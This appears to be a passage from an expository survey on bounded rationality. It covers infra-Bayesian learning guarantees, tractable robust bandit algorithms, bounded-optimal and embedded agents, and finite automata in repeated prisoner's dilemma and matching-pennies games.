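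Much work on adversarial learning compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy instead use the guaranteed value, a lower standard that a learner can meet, because in some of these multi-step problems the regret relative to the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length.

### Whether worst-case choice is too cautious

Planning for the worst can look absurd. The worst case for almost any plan is that the person making it dies in the next few seconds, and nobody plans on that basis. The usual reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent uses the worst case only within each hypothesis. It can still have a prior over hypotheses and choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

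$$\sum_h w(h)\,\min_{\mu \in h} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[r]$$

where $w(h)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $h$. One hypothesis may be that the chance of sudden death is below one in a million, and an agent that learns it can plan accordingly. A hypothesis on which nothing the agent does makes any difference adds the same amount to every policy, so it has no effect on the choice.

The regret bounds support this reply. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads in 90% of odd rounds, chosen at random. A matcher that considered only the pattern in even rounds would average 0.75, while always playing heads would average 0.95. But if the matcher's class also contains the last hypothesis in the table, which is true of this opponent, a matcher with low regret on that hypothesis will average close to 0.925 or better. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis does about as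 well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

If none of its hypotheses rules out a disaster, a cautious agent may still choose an action that keeps a little value in the disaster but gives up much more in the ordinary case. The strength of the reply therefore depends on which hypotheses the agent has.

### When a partial hypothesis is false

The guarantee holds only while some hypothesis in the class is true. If the mismatcher switches to tails in even rounds after round 1,000, a matcher that considers only "always heads in even rounds" loses every even round from then on. Weaker hypotheses are true of more opponents but guarantee less.

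Partial hypotheses make this requirement much easier to meet than ordinary realizability, which demands a complete description. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects around it with fixed probabilities, but can describe the people only with a set of possible behaviours. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a related way to save memory, in which an agent can merge many detailed states of the world into one coarse state and use a credal set for what might happen next. The agent then doesn't model the details, but it still has a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world.

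Hypotheses strong enough to guarantee good results in a complicated world might need almost as much detail as a complete model, and nothing in the theory rules this out. The matcher did well because half of its opponent's moves were trivial to describe, but an opponent of equal size may have no such pattern. Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), calls the general guarantees that researchers could then prove for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", although he thinks the theory may bring the question closer to an answer.

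### Who can see the coin

The guarantee of 0.75 also assumes that the mismatcher can't foresee the matcher's coin tosses, as randomising against a predictor always does. In the bandit problems, the adversary chooses after it sees the arm, so if the arms were "heads" and "tails", it could win every odd round. The guarantee holds only if the arm is the probability of heads and the toss comes after the adversary's choice. Kosoy allows for this by treating a randomised decision as a single decision in a larger set.

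Diffractor and Vanessa avoid the assumption by using only deterministic policies. In their account, an agent that wants to randomise sends a number to a random number generator that is part of the environment. The agent's hypotheses can include the possibilities that the generator is biased, that an opponent can read it, or that it doesn't exist. If the matcher knows only that its coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, it can guarantee 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.7 overall. If the mismatcher may be able to read a fair coin in up to 10% of odd rounds, the guarantee is 0.45 in odd rounds and 0.725 overall. If the mismatcher may be able to read every toss, the overall guarantee falls to 0.5, which comes entirely from the even rounds.

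### The cost of computing a guarantee

A short hypothesis can be hard to use, because finding the action with the best worst-case outcome may take a long calculation. Appel and Kosoy's bounds are in terms of rounds of experience, not computing steps, and their algorithm for multi-step decisions isn't efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$ in that setting.

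*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a special case of the bandit problem. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The solution set of these equations must not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball.

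Their first algorithm keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts small. If some arm has no possible outcome in the ellipsoid, the learner tries that arm first. Otherwise, it chooses the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, plays it for a block of $n$ rounds, and averages the outcomes. If the average is outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The learner thus ignores bad outcomes until the adversary produces them, and loses nothing if they never occur.

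Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about $\log n$ of them. A block that leads to an enlargement can cost about $n$ points. In the others, the noise in the average costs about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most

$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}$$

which is smallest, up to a constant, when $n = T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds this gives blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret on the order of 10,000 points. A second algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes depart clearly enough from the ellipsoid, which reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 points on the same scale. Both algorithms run in polynomial time.

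Small changes to this special case make the problem NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time solution would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list, or if the arms form a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee, unless every problem in that family can be solved efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

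The problem is much easier with only a few arms. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, then runs quickly and has a regret of about $\sqrt T$, without using any hypotheses about the opponent. A matcher that ran one copy of Exp3 for even rounds and another for odd rounds would also approach an average of at least 0.75, provided the mismatcher couldn't foresee its random choices. Partial hypotheses are more useful when there are too many actions to try one by one, but the best guarantee can also be hard to compute in these problems. A bounded agent may therefore have a true partial model of its opponent and still not have time to work out which action is best under that model.

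## Choosing the best program that fits the machine

An agent that can't find its best action in time still has to act, and its program determines what it does. One response to limited computing is therefore to look for the best program the agent's machine can run, rather than the best action.

The best program a machine can run does not always choose the best action. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a player who receives a random odd number of 100 bits and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one costs 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1 dollar. Suppose the machine is too slow to test the number. Only about 3% of these numbers are prime, so a program that always answers "composite" loses about 27 dollars on average, and one that always answers "prime" loses far more. The best program always declines, although the correct answer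 would earn more for any particular number.

### Bounded optimality

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this idea precise. An agent function $f$ gives an action for every sequence of observations. Let $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ be its expected utility over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f}\; V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

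The maximum covers every function, including those that no machine can compute in time. Now take a particular machine $M$, and let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs it can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of what $l$ does when it runs on $M$, delays included. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find perfect moves, but it would lose on time, so it scores badly. With 8 megabytes of memory there are $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected result under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

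The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should take the cost of deliberation into account in each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best way to deliberate is itself a computation, often harder than the original decision. AIXItl has a similar problem, because its search over bounded programs takes far more steps than any of those programs does. A bounded-optimal program fits its machine by definition, and it doesn't have to compute that it is the best one.

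For simple machines, Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program. Suppose an agent has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the deadline is at 10 seconds, the agent should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.21. The 5-second procedure has an expected value of 0.25, as does running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one.

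They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and must finish each letter before the next arrives. At the best arrival rate, around six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks, from fast to slow, did about 7% better than the best single network with the same computing power.

Strict optimality is hard to prove for richer programs, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. Let $V^*$ be a program's lowest utility in any environment of complexity $n$. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

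$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

where $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to do as well as any other.

A constant factor of this kind can decide a game between agents of comparable size, although computer scientists often ignore such factors, which is reasonable for a task like sorting mail. The mismatcher that beat a million-step matcher in every round needed only a tenth more steps. A matcher that would be excellent on a machine four times as fast may lose every round on the machine it runs on.

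### An agent that its world computes

Russell and Subramanian's definition still places the machine outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it, read its memory or give it more time. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation by letting the environment compute the agent.

Let $\pi_t$ be everything in the agent's memory at step $t$, program and data together, and let $\pi_{<t}$ be the sequence of earlier contents. The best agent is the initial program

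$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\Pi^l$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ determine how much each step counts.

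Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has a single maximum, at the start. After that, the world computes everything, including the agent's "decisions" and any changes to its code. The formula has no time limit because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. The limit $l$ applies only to the length of the first program, which might otherwise be infinite. Orseau and Ring interpret it as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write.

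One of their examples uses a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. To protect its heart, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them, but its program doesn't need to contain a statement of the goal.

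The definition depends heavily on $\rho$. Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains the agent's code, for each agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, and the best one depends on how likely such environments are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework provides no way to calculate $\rho$ from observations, and concludes that it can't be the basis for solving the problem of embedded agents.

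### The designer outside the world

Demski and Garrabrant point out that $\arg\max$ needs a function from actions to rewards, while an embedded agent has only an environment that contains it. Orseau and Ring apply $\arg\max$ to programs, so someone has to compare the results of every possible program. In their account for MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant object that this requires a kind of super-intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. An embedded agent cannot step outside its environment to decide how it should think.

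The objection is especially serious when the world contains another agent of comparable size. To score a matcher exactly, the designer has to work out what the mismatcher would do against it, then repeat this for every other possible matcher. Even with programs of only 20 bits, there are about a million candidates. If each match takes a million steps, the comparison takes about $10^{12}$ steps, far more than either player has.

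Orseau and Ring anticipate part of this objection by noting that the programmers who write an agent's first program are also part of the environment, so people inside the world make the choice in the formula. The two consider the formula a precise statement of what builders of general AI are trying to achieve. They also remark that a related formula has an uncomputable definition but a computable agent as its solution. The best reply is therefore that the formula sets a standard, which a program can meet even if it cannot check that it does.

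This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't explain how an agent inside the world should form its beliefs, which is the account Demski and Garrabrant are looking for. It leaves that problem to the programmers, who are bounded too.

Russell and Subramanian partly solve it with a learning algorithm that tries procedures on sample tasks and estimates their quality. If each learned procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best of its kind and each estimate is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the true value, the resulting program is within $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$ of bounded optimality. But this learner is outside the agent, and the guarantee assumes that new tasks keep coming from the same distribution. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that an agent's own learning may change later tasks. This can happen when an opponent adapts to the agent.

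In a paper MIRI announced in 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied self-modifying agents, which try to choose their own successors from inside the world, in Orseau and Ring's setting. If such an agent reasons about its future versions in one naive way, it can put off an important task forever, because each version can conclude that a later one will do it.

### Automata that cannot count to 100

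When two designers choose programs for the same game, each one's best choice depends on the other's, so the natural standard is a Nash equilibrium between programs. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that limiting the programs' complexity can change which equilibria exist. Russell and Subramanian describe this as essentially a result about bounded optimality. Neyman's programs see only each other's moves, unlike the programs that read each other's code.

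Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, with the same payoffs as before. Without computational limits, both should defect in round 100, since neither can be punished later. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. In every equilibrium, they defect throughout and get 100 points each.

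Each player now chooses a finite automaton. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines an automaton as a machine with a fixed number of states, one of which is the starting state. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. The grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, needs only two states.

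Two grim triggers cooperate throughout and get 200 points each. If a player deviates by defecting for the first time in round $k$, its best total is

$$2(k-1) + 3 + (100-k) = k + 101$$

This is 201 for $k = 100$ and 200 for $k = 99$, so only a first defection in the last round is profitable. The automaton then has to cooperate 99 times and defect once, which takes a different state for each of the 100 rounds. Because the opponent makes the same move every time, an automaton that was ever in the same state twice would loop from then on, and its state in round 100 would be one in which it had already cooperated.

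The two grim triggers are therefore an equilibrium if each player's limit is between 2 and 99 states. With 100 states, either player could gain a point by defecting at the end. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the limit, so the limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Cooperation can survive even if only one player is unable to count the rounds. Suppose Row has between 2 and 97 states and Column has no limit. Row plays grim trigger. Column cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, but switches to permanent defection if Row defects earlier. Column gets 201 points, the most it can get against grim trigger. Row gets 198 and can't gain by deviating, because it can't delay a first defection beyond round 97, and the formula above gives at most 198 for defecting by then. Both players still do far better than two unlimited players would.

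Neyman's theory also covers automata with enough states to count the rounds if they use those states only for counting. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, as two-player games get longer, equilibrium payoffs come to include every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it can secure for itself. This holds when at least one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

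According to Halpern and Pass, the equilibria behind such results fill the automata's memory by making them remember a stretch of random moves. Ten moves have 1,024 possible sequences, so an automaton that had to remember which one occurred and also count the other 90 rounds would need about 92,000 states. Halpern and Pass doubt that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate.

The theorem is about the limit as games get longer, so it gives no exact threshold for 100 rounds. But a cap on size no longer matters once it allows $2^{100}-1$ states, because an automaton with one state for each possible sequence of the opponent's earlier moves can play any deterministic strategy in the 100-round game. If both players have that many states, the only outcome is again defection in every round.

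Two players limited to 99 states can score twice as much as unlimited players, because their limits make a different behaviour rational.

### How much a larger memory gains

In games of pure conflict, a moderate difference in size matters much less. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath proved this in 1993 for repeated zero-sum games between automata. Neyman uses matching pennies to introduce the result.

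Let the smaller player have $n$ states and the larger $m$. Each player may choose its automaton at random before the game begins. The smaller player can toss a fair coin $n$ times, build an automaton that plays the results in order, and repeat them forever. The larger player doesn't know the tosses. At the start of each repetition, its automaton is in one of only $m$ states. From any particular state, the chance that it wins by more than $\varepsilon$ points per round over the next $n$ rounds is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$. The chance that this happens from any of the $m$ states is therefore at most

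$$m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is about 0.2%. So a player with a thousand times as many states wins at most about 0.2 points per round on average, however long the game lasts. If the smaller player has 10,000 states and the larger 100 million, the limit falls to about 0.07 points.

Ben-Porath's condition is about how fast the larger size $m(n)$ grows with the smaller one. If

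$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\log m(n)}{n} = 0$$

then the smaller player can secure an average that approaches or exceeds the value of the one-round game, which is 0 in matching pennies. Any polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$, meets this condition.

Size becomes an advantage when $m$ grows exponentially. In matching pennies, the larger player can eventually win almost every round if $m(n)$ is at least $e^{Kn}$ for some $K$ above $\ln 2$, a growth rate slightly faster than $2^n$. Its automaton guesses the opponent's next $n$ moves at random. If they are all correct, the opponent must have returned to an earlier state within those rounds. The automaton then guesses where the loop began and, if it is right again, wins every round from then on. If a guess fails, it tries another. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least $1/(n2^n)$, so the automaton needs a very large supply of guesses.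 The survey leaves the exact value open between these two growth rates.

This result is consistent with the earlier contest, in which a mismatcher with a tenth more computing time won every round. That mismatcher had the matcher's code, whereas here the larger player sees only moves and the smaller one has chosen its automaton at random.

A player with sufficiently more states than its opponent doesn't need to randomise. Neyman proves that when $m \log m$ becomes negligible compared with $n$, some fixed sequence of $n$ moves secures nearly the value of the game against every automaton with $m$ states. This holds even if the opponent's designer knows the sequence, because the opponent has too few states to keep track of it.

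### When computation has a price

Automata have a fixed limit on their number of states, with no penalty for using states below it. In Halpern and Pass's machine games, players choose Turing machines and lose utility for the computation these use. Each player's utility depends on the moves and on a complexity number for each machine, which can represent running time, memory, program length or something else.

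Their example is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A player also loses 1 point for using a machine that always plays the same move, or 2 points for using one that randomises. If both players choose each move at random a third of the time, they average 0 in the game and −2 after the deduction. Either could switch to always playing rock, which still averages 0 against a random opponent but brings a deduction of only 1.

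The same reasoning rules out every other equilibrium with a randomising player. Against any given opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a mixture before deductions, and one point less is deducted for using it. So in an equilibrium both players would have to use fixed moves. But then at least one player is not winning and could win by switching to the move that beats its opponent's. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, although the version without deductions has one. Matching pennies also has no equilibrium with these deductions, for the same reason.

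The result doesn't depend on the size of the charge. If the charge for randomising is only 0.01 higher than for a fixed move, there is still no exact equilibrium. But two players who randomise evenly could each gain only 0.01 by switching to a fixed move, so they are in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with an epsilon of 0.01. The lack of an exact equilibrium makes little practical difference to agents that ignore such small gains.

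An equilibrium can also fail to exist when randomising does not reduce a player's payoff. Suppose a program's first 10,000 steps leave its payoff unchanged, later steps reduce it, and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A program that tosses at most $T$ times can produce only probabilities that are multiples of $1/2^T$, so it cannot give each of three moves a probability of exactly one third. It can toss twice, assign three of the four results to the three moves, and try again after two tails. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that it still has no move is about $10^{-3010}$, and even that small chance rules out an exact equilibrium. Matching pennies avoids the problem because it needs probabilities of one half, which a single toss gives exactly.

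Halpern and Pass argue that the equilibrium disappears essentially because using randomness lowers a player's payoff. They prove that if computation does not lower payoffs, every machine game with computable payoffs and finitely many inputs and moves has an equilibrium that machines can play. These machines may have no fixed time limit, as the one-third example requires.

A price on memory can have the opposite effect and create an equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 points and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Each machine receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory of its own. Its best rival plays tit-for-tat until the last round and then defects, which gains 2 points but requires a counter. With $N$ rounds and a discount factor $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium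 if $N$ is above 2 and using memory costs at least

$$2\delta^N$$

For $\delta = 0.9$, this is about 0.00005 points with 100 rounds and about 1.46 with three. A tiny penalty is therefore enough in a long game, mainly because discounting makes the last round almost worthless.

Imperfect randomness can also be good enough when players lose points for the computation they use to predict it. Halpern and Pass describe a tennis server who stretches a short random seed into a long series of serves to the left or right, and a receiver who can guess each one or not try. If no program within the receiver's computing limits guesses right with a probability above 0.501, guessing gains at most 0.2 points over 100 serves. A receiver who would lose more than that by running the program won't guess, so the server has no reason to randomise better.

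Halpern and Pass assume that the players know the complexity of every machine and can find the best one without any penalty for the search. Here, too, the limits on the program don't apply to choosing it. They say this assumption suits players with enough experience of the game, and note that the model can include uncertainty about complexity.

### What counts as size

These conclusions depend heavily on which resource the theory limits. A hundred states fit in seven bits of memory, so a player that can't count to 100 is extremely small. The condition for cooperation in longer games is roughly that a player's memory, in bits, is small compared with the number of rounds. For programs with a million bits, this means far more than a million rounds. A limit on program length or running time would hardly prevent counting, since a counter takes a few lines of code and a few steps per round.

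Ben-Porath's result changes even more when size is measured in bits of program and memory together instead of states. An automaton that repeats 1,000 coin tosses has 1,000 states, which ten bits of working memory can represent, but its program has to contain the 1,000 tosses. An opponent can record 1,000 moves and then predict that they will repeat. This takes a short program and a little over 1,000 bits of working memory, or more than $2^{1000}$ states. The two machines are therefore about the same size in bits, despite the difference in states, and the opponent wins every round from the 1,001st onward.

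Different kinds of machine may not have a common scale. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) lets one player use an automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple neural network. Each can play some strategies that the other can't. Cooperation in almost all rounds is still an equilibrium outcome under a condition on the machines' complexity, so this part of Neyman's result doesn't depend on both players being automata.

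When a model penalizes players for computation, the choice of penalties matters as much as the decision to include them. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that, for any computable strategies, some penalties make them the best choice whatever the other players do. An explanation based on penalties therefore needs independent evidence for them. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the penalty for using memory by showing people how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma remain. If the players then behave differently, keeping count was probably a burden for them.

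In the more recent *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues explicitly define complexity as the length of the shortest program for the universal computer that also simulates the agent. This measures every agent in that world the same way, but the same behaviour could have a different complexity in another world.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares systems by the performance they can reach with each amount of work, holding fixed how much outside information they receive. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, using no more work. Often neither dominates. For example, one chess engine may be better with little computation and another with a lot. The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the system, because an opening book of analysed moves can be treated as part of the engine or as outside help.

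This choice affects which agents count as equals. If the matcher's program is deterministic, someone could calculate its moves in advance for a year of daily rounds and give the mismatcher a table of 365 bits. The mismatcher could then win every round in a few steps, even though it would be by far the smaller player if we measured size by steps taken during the game.
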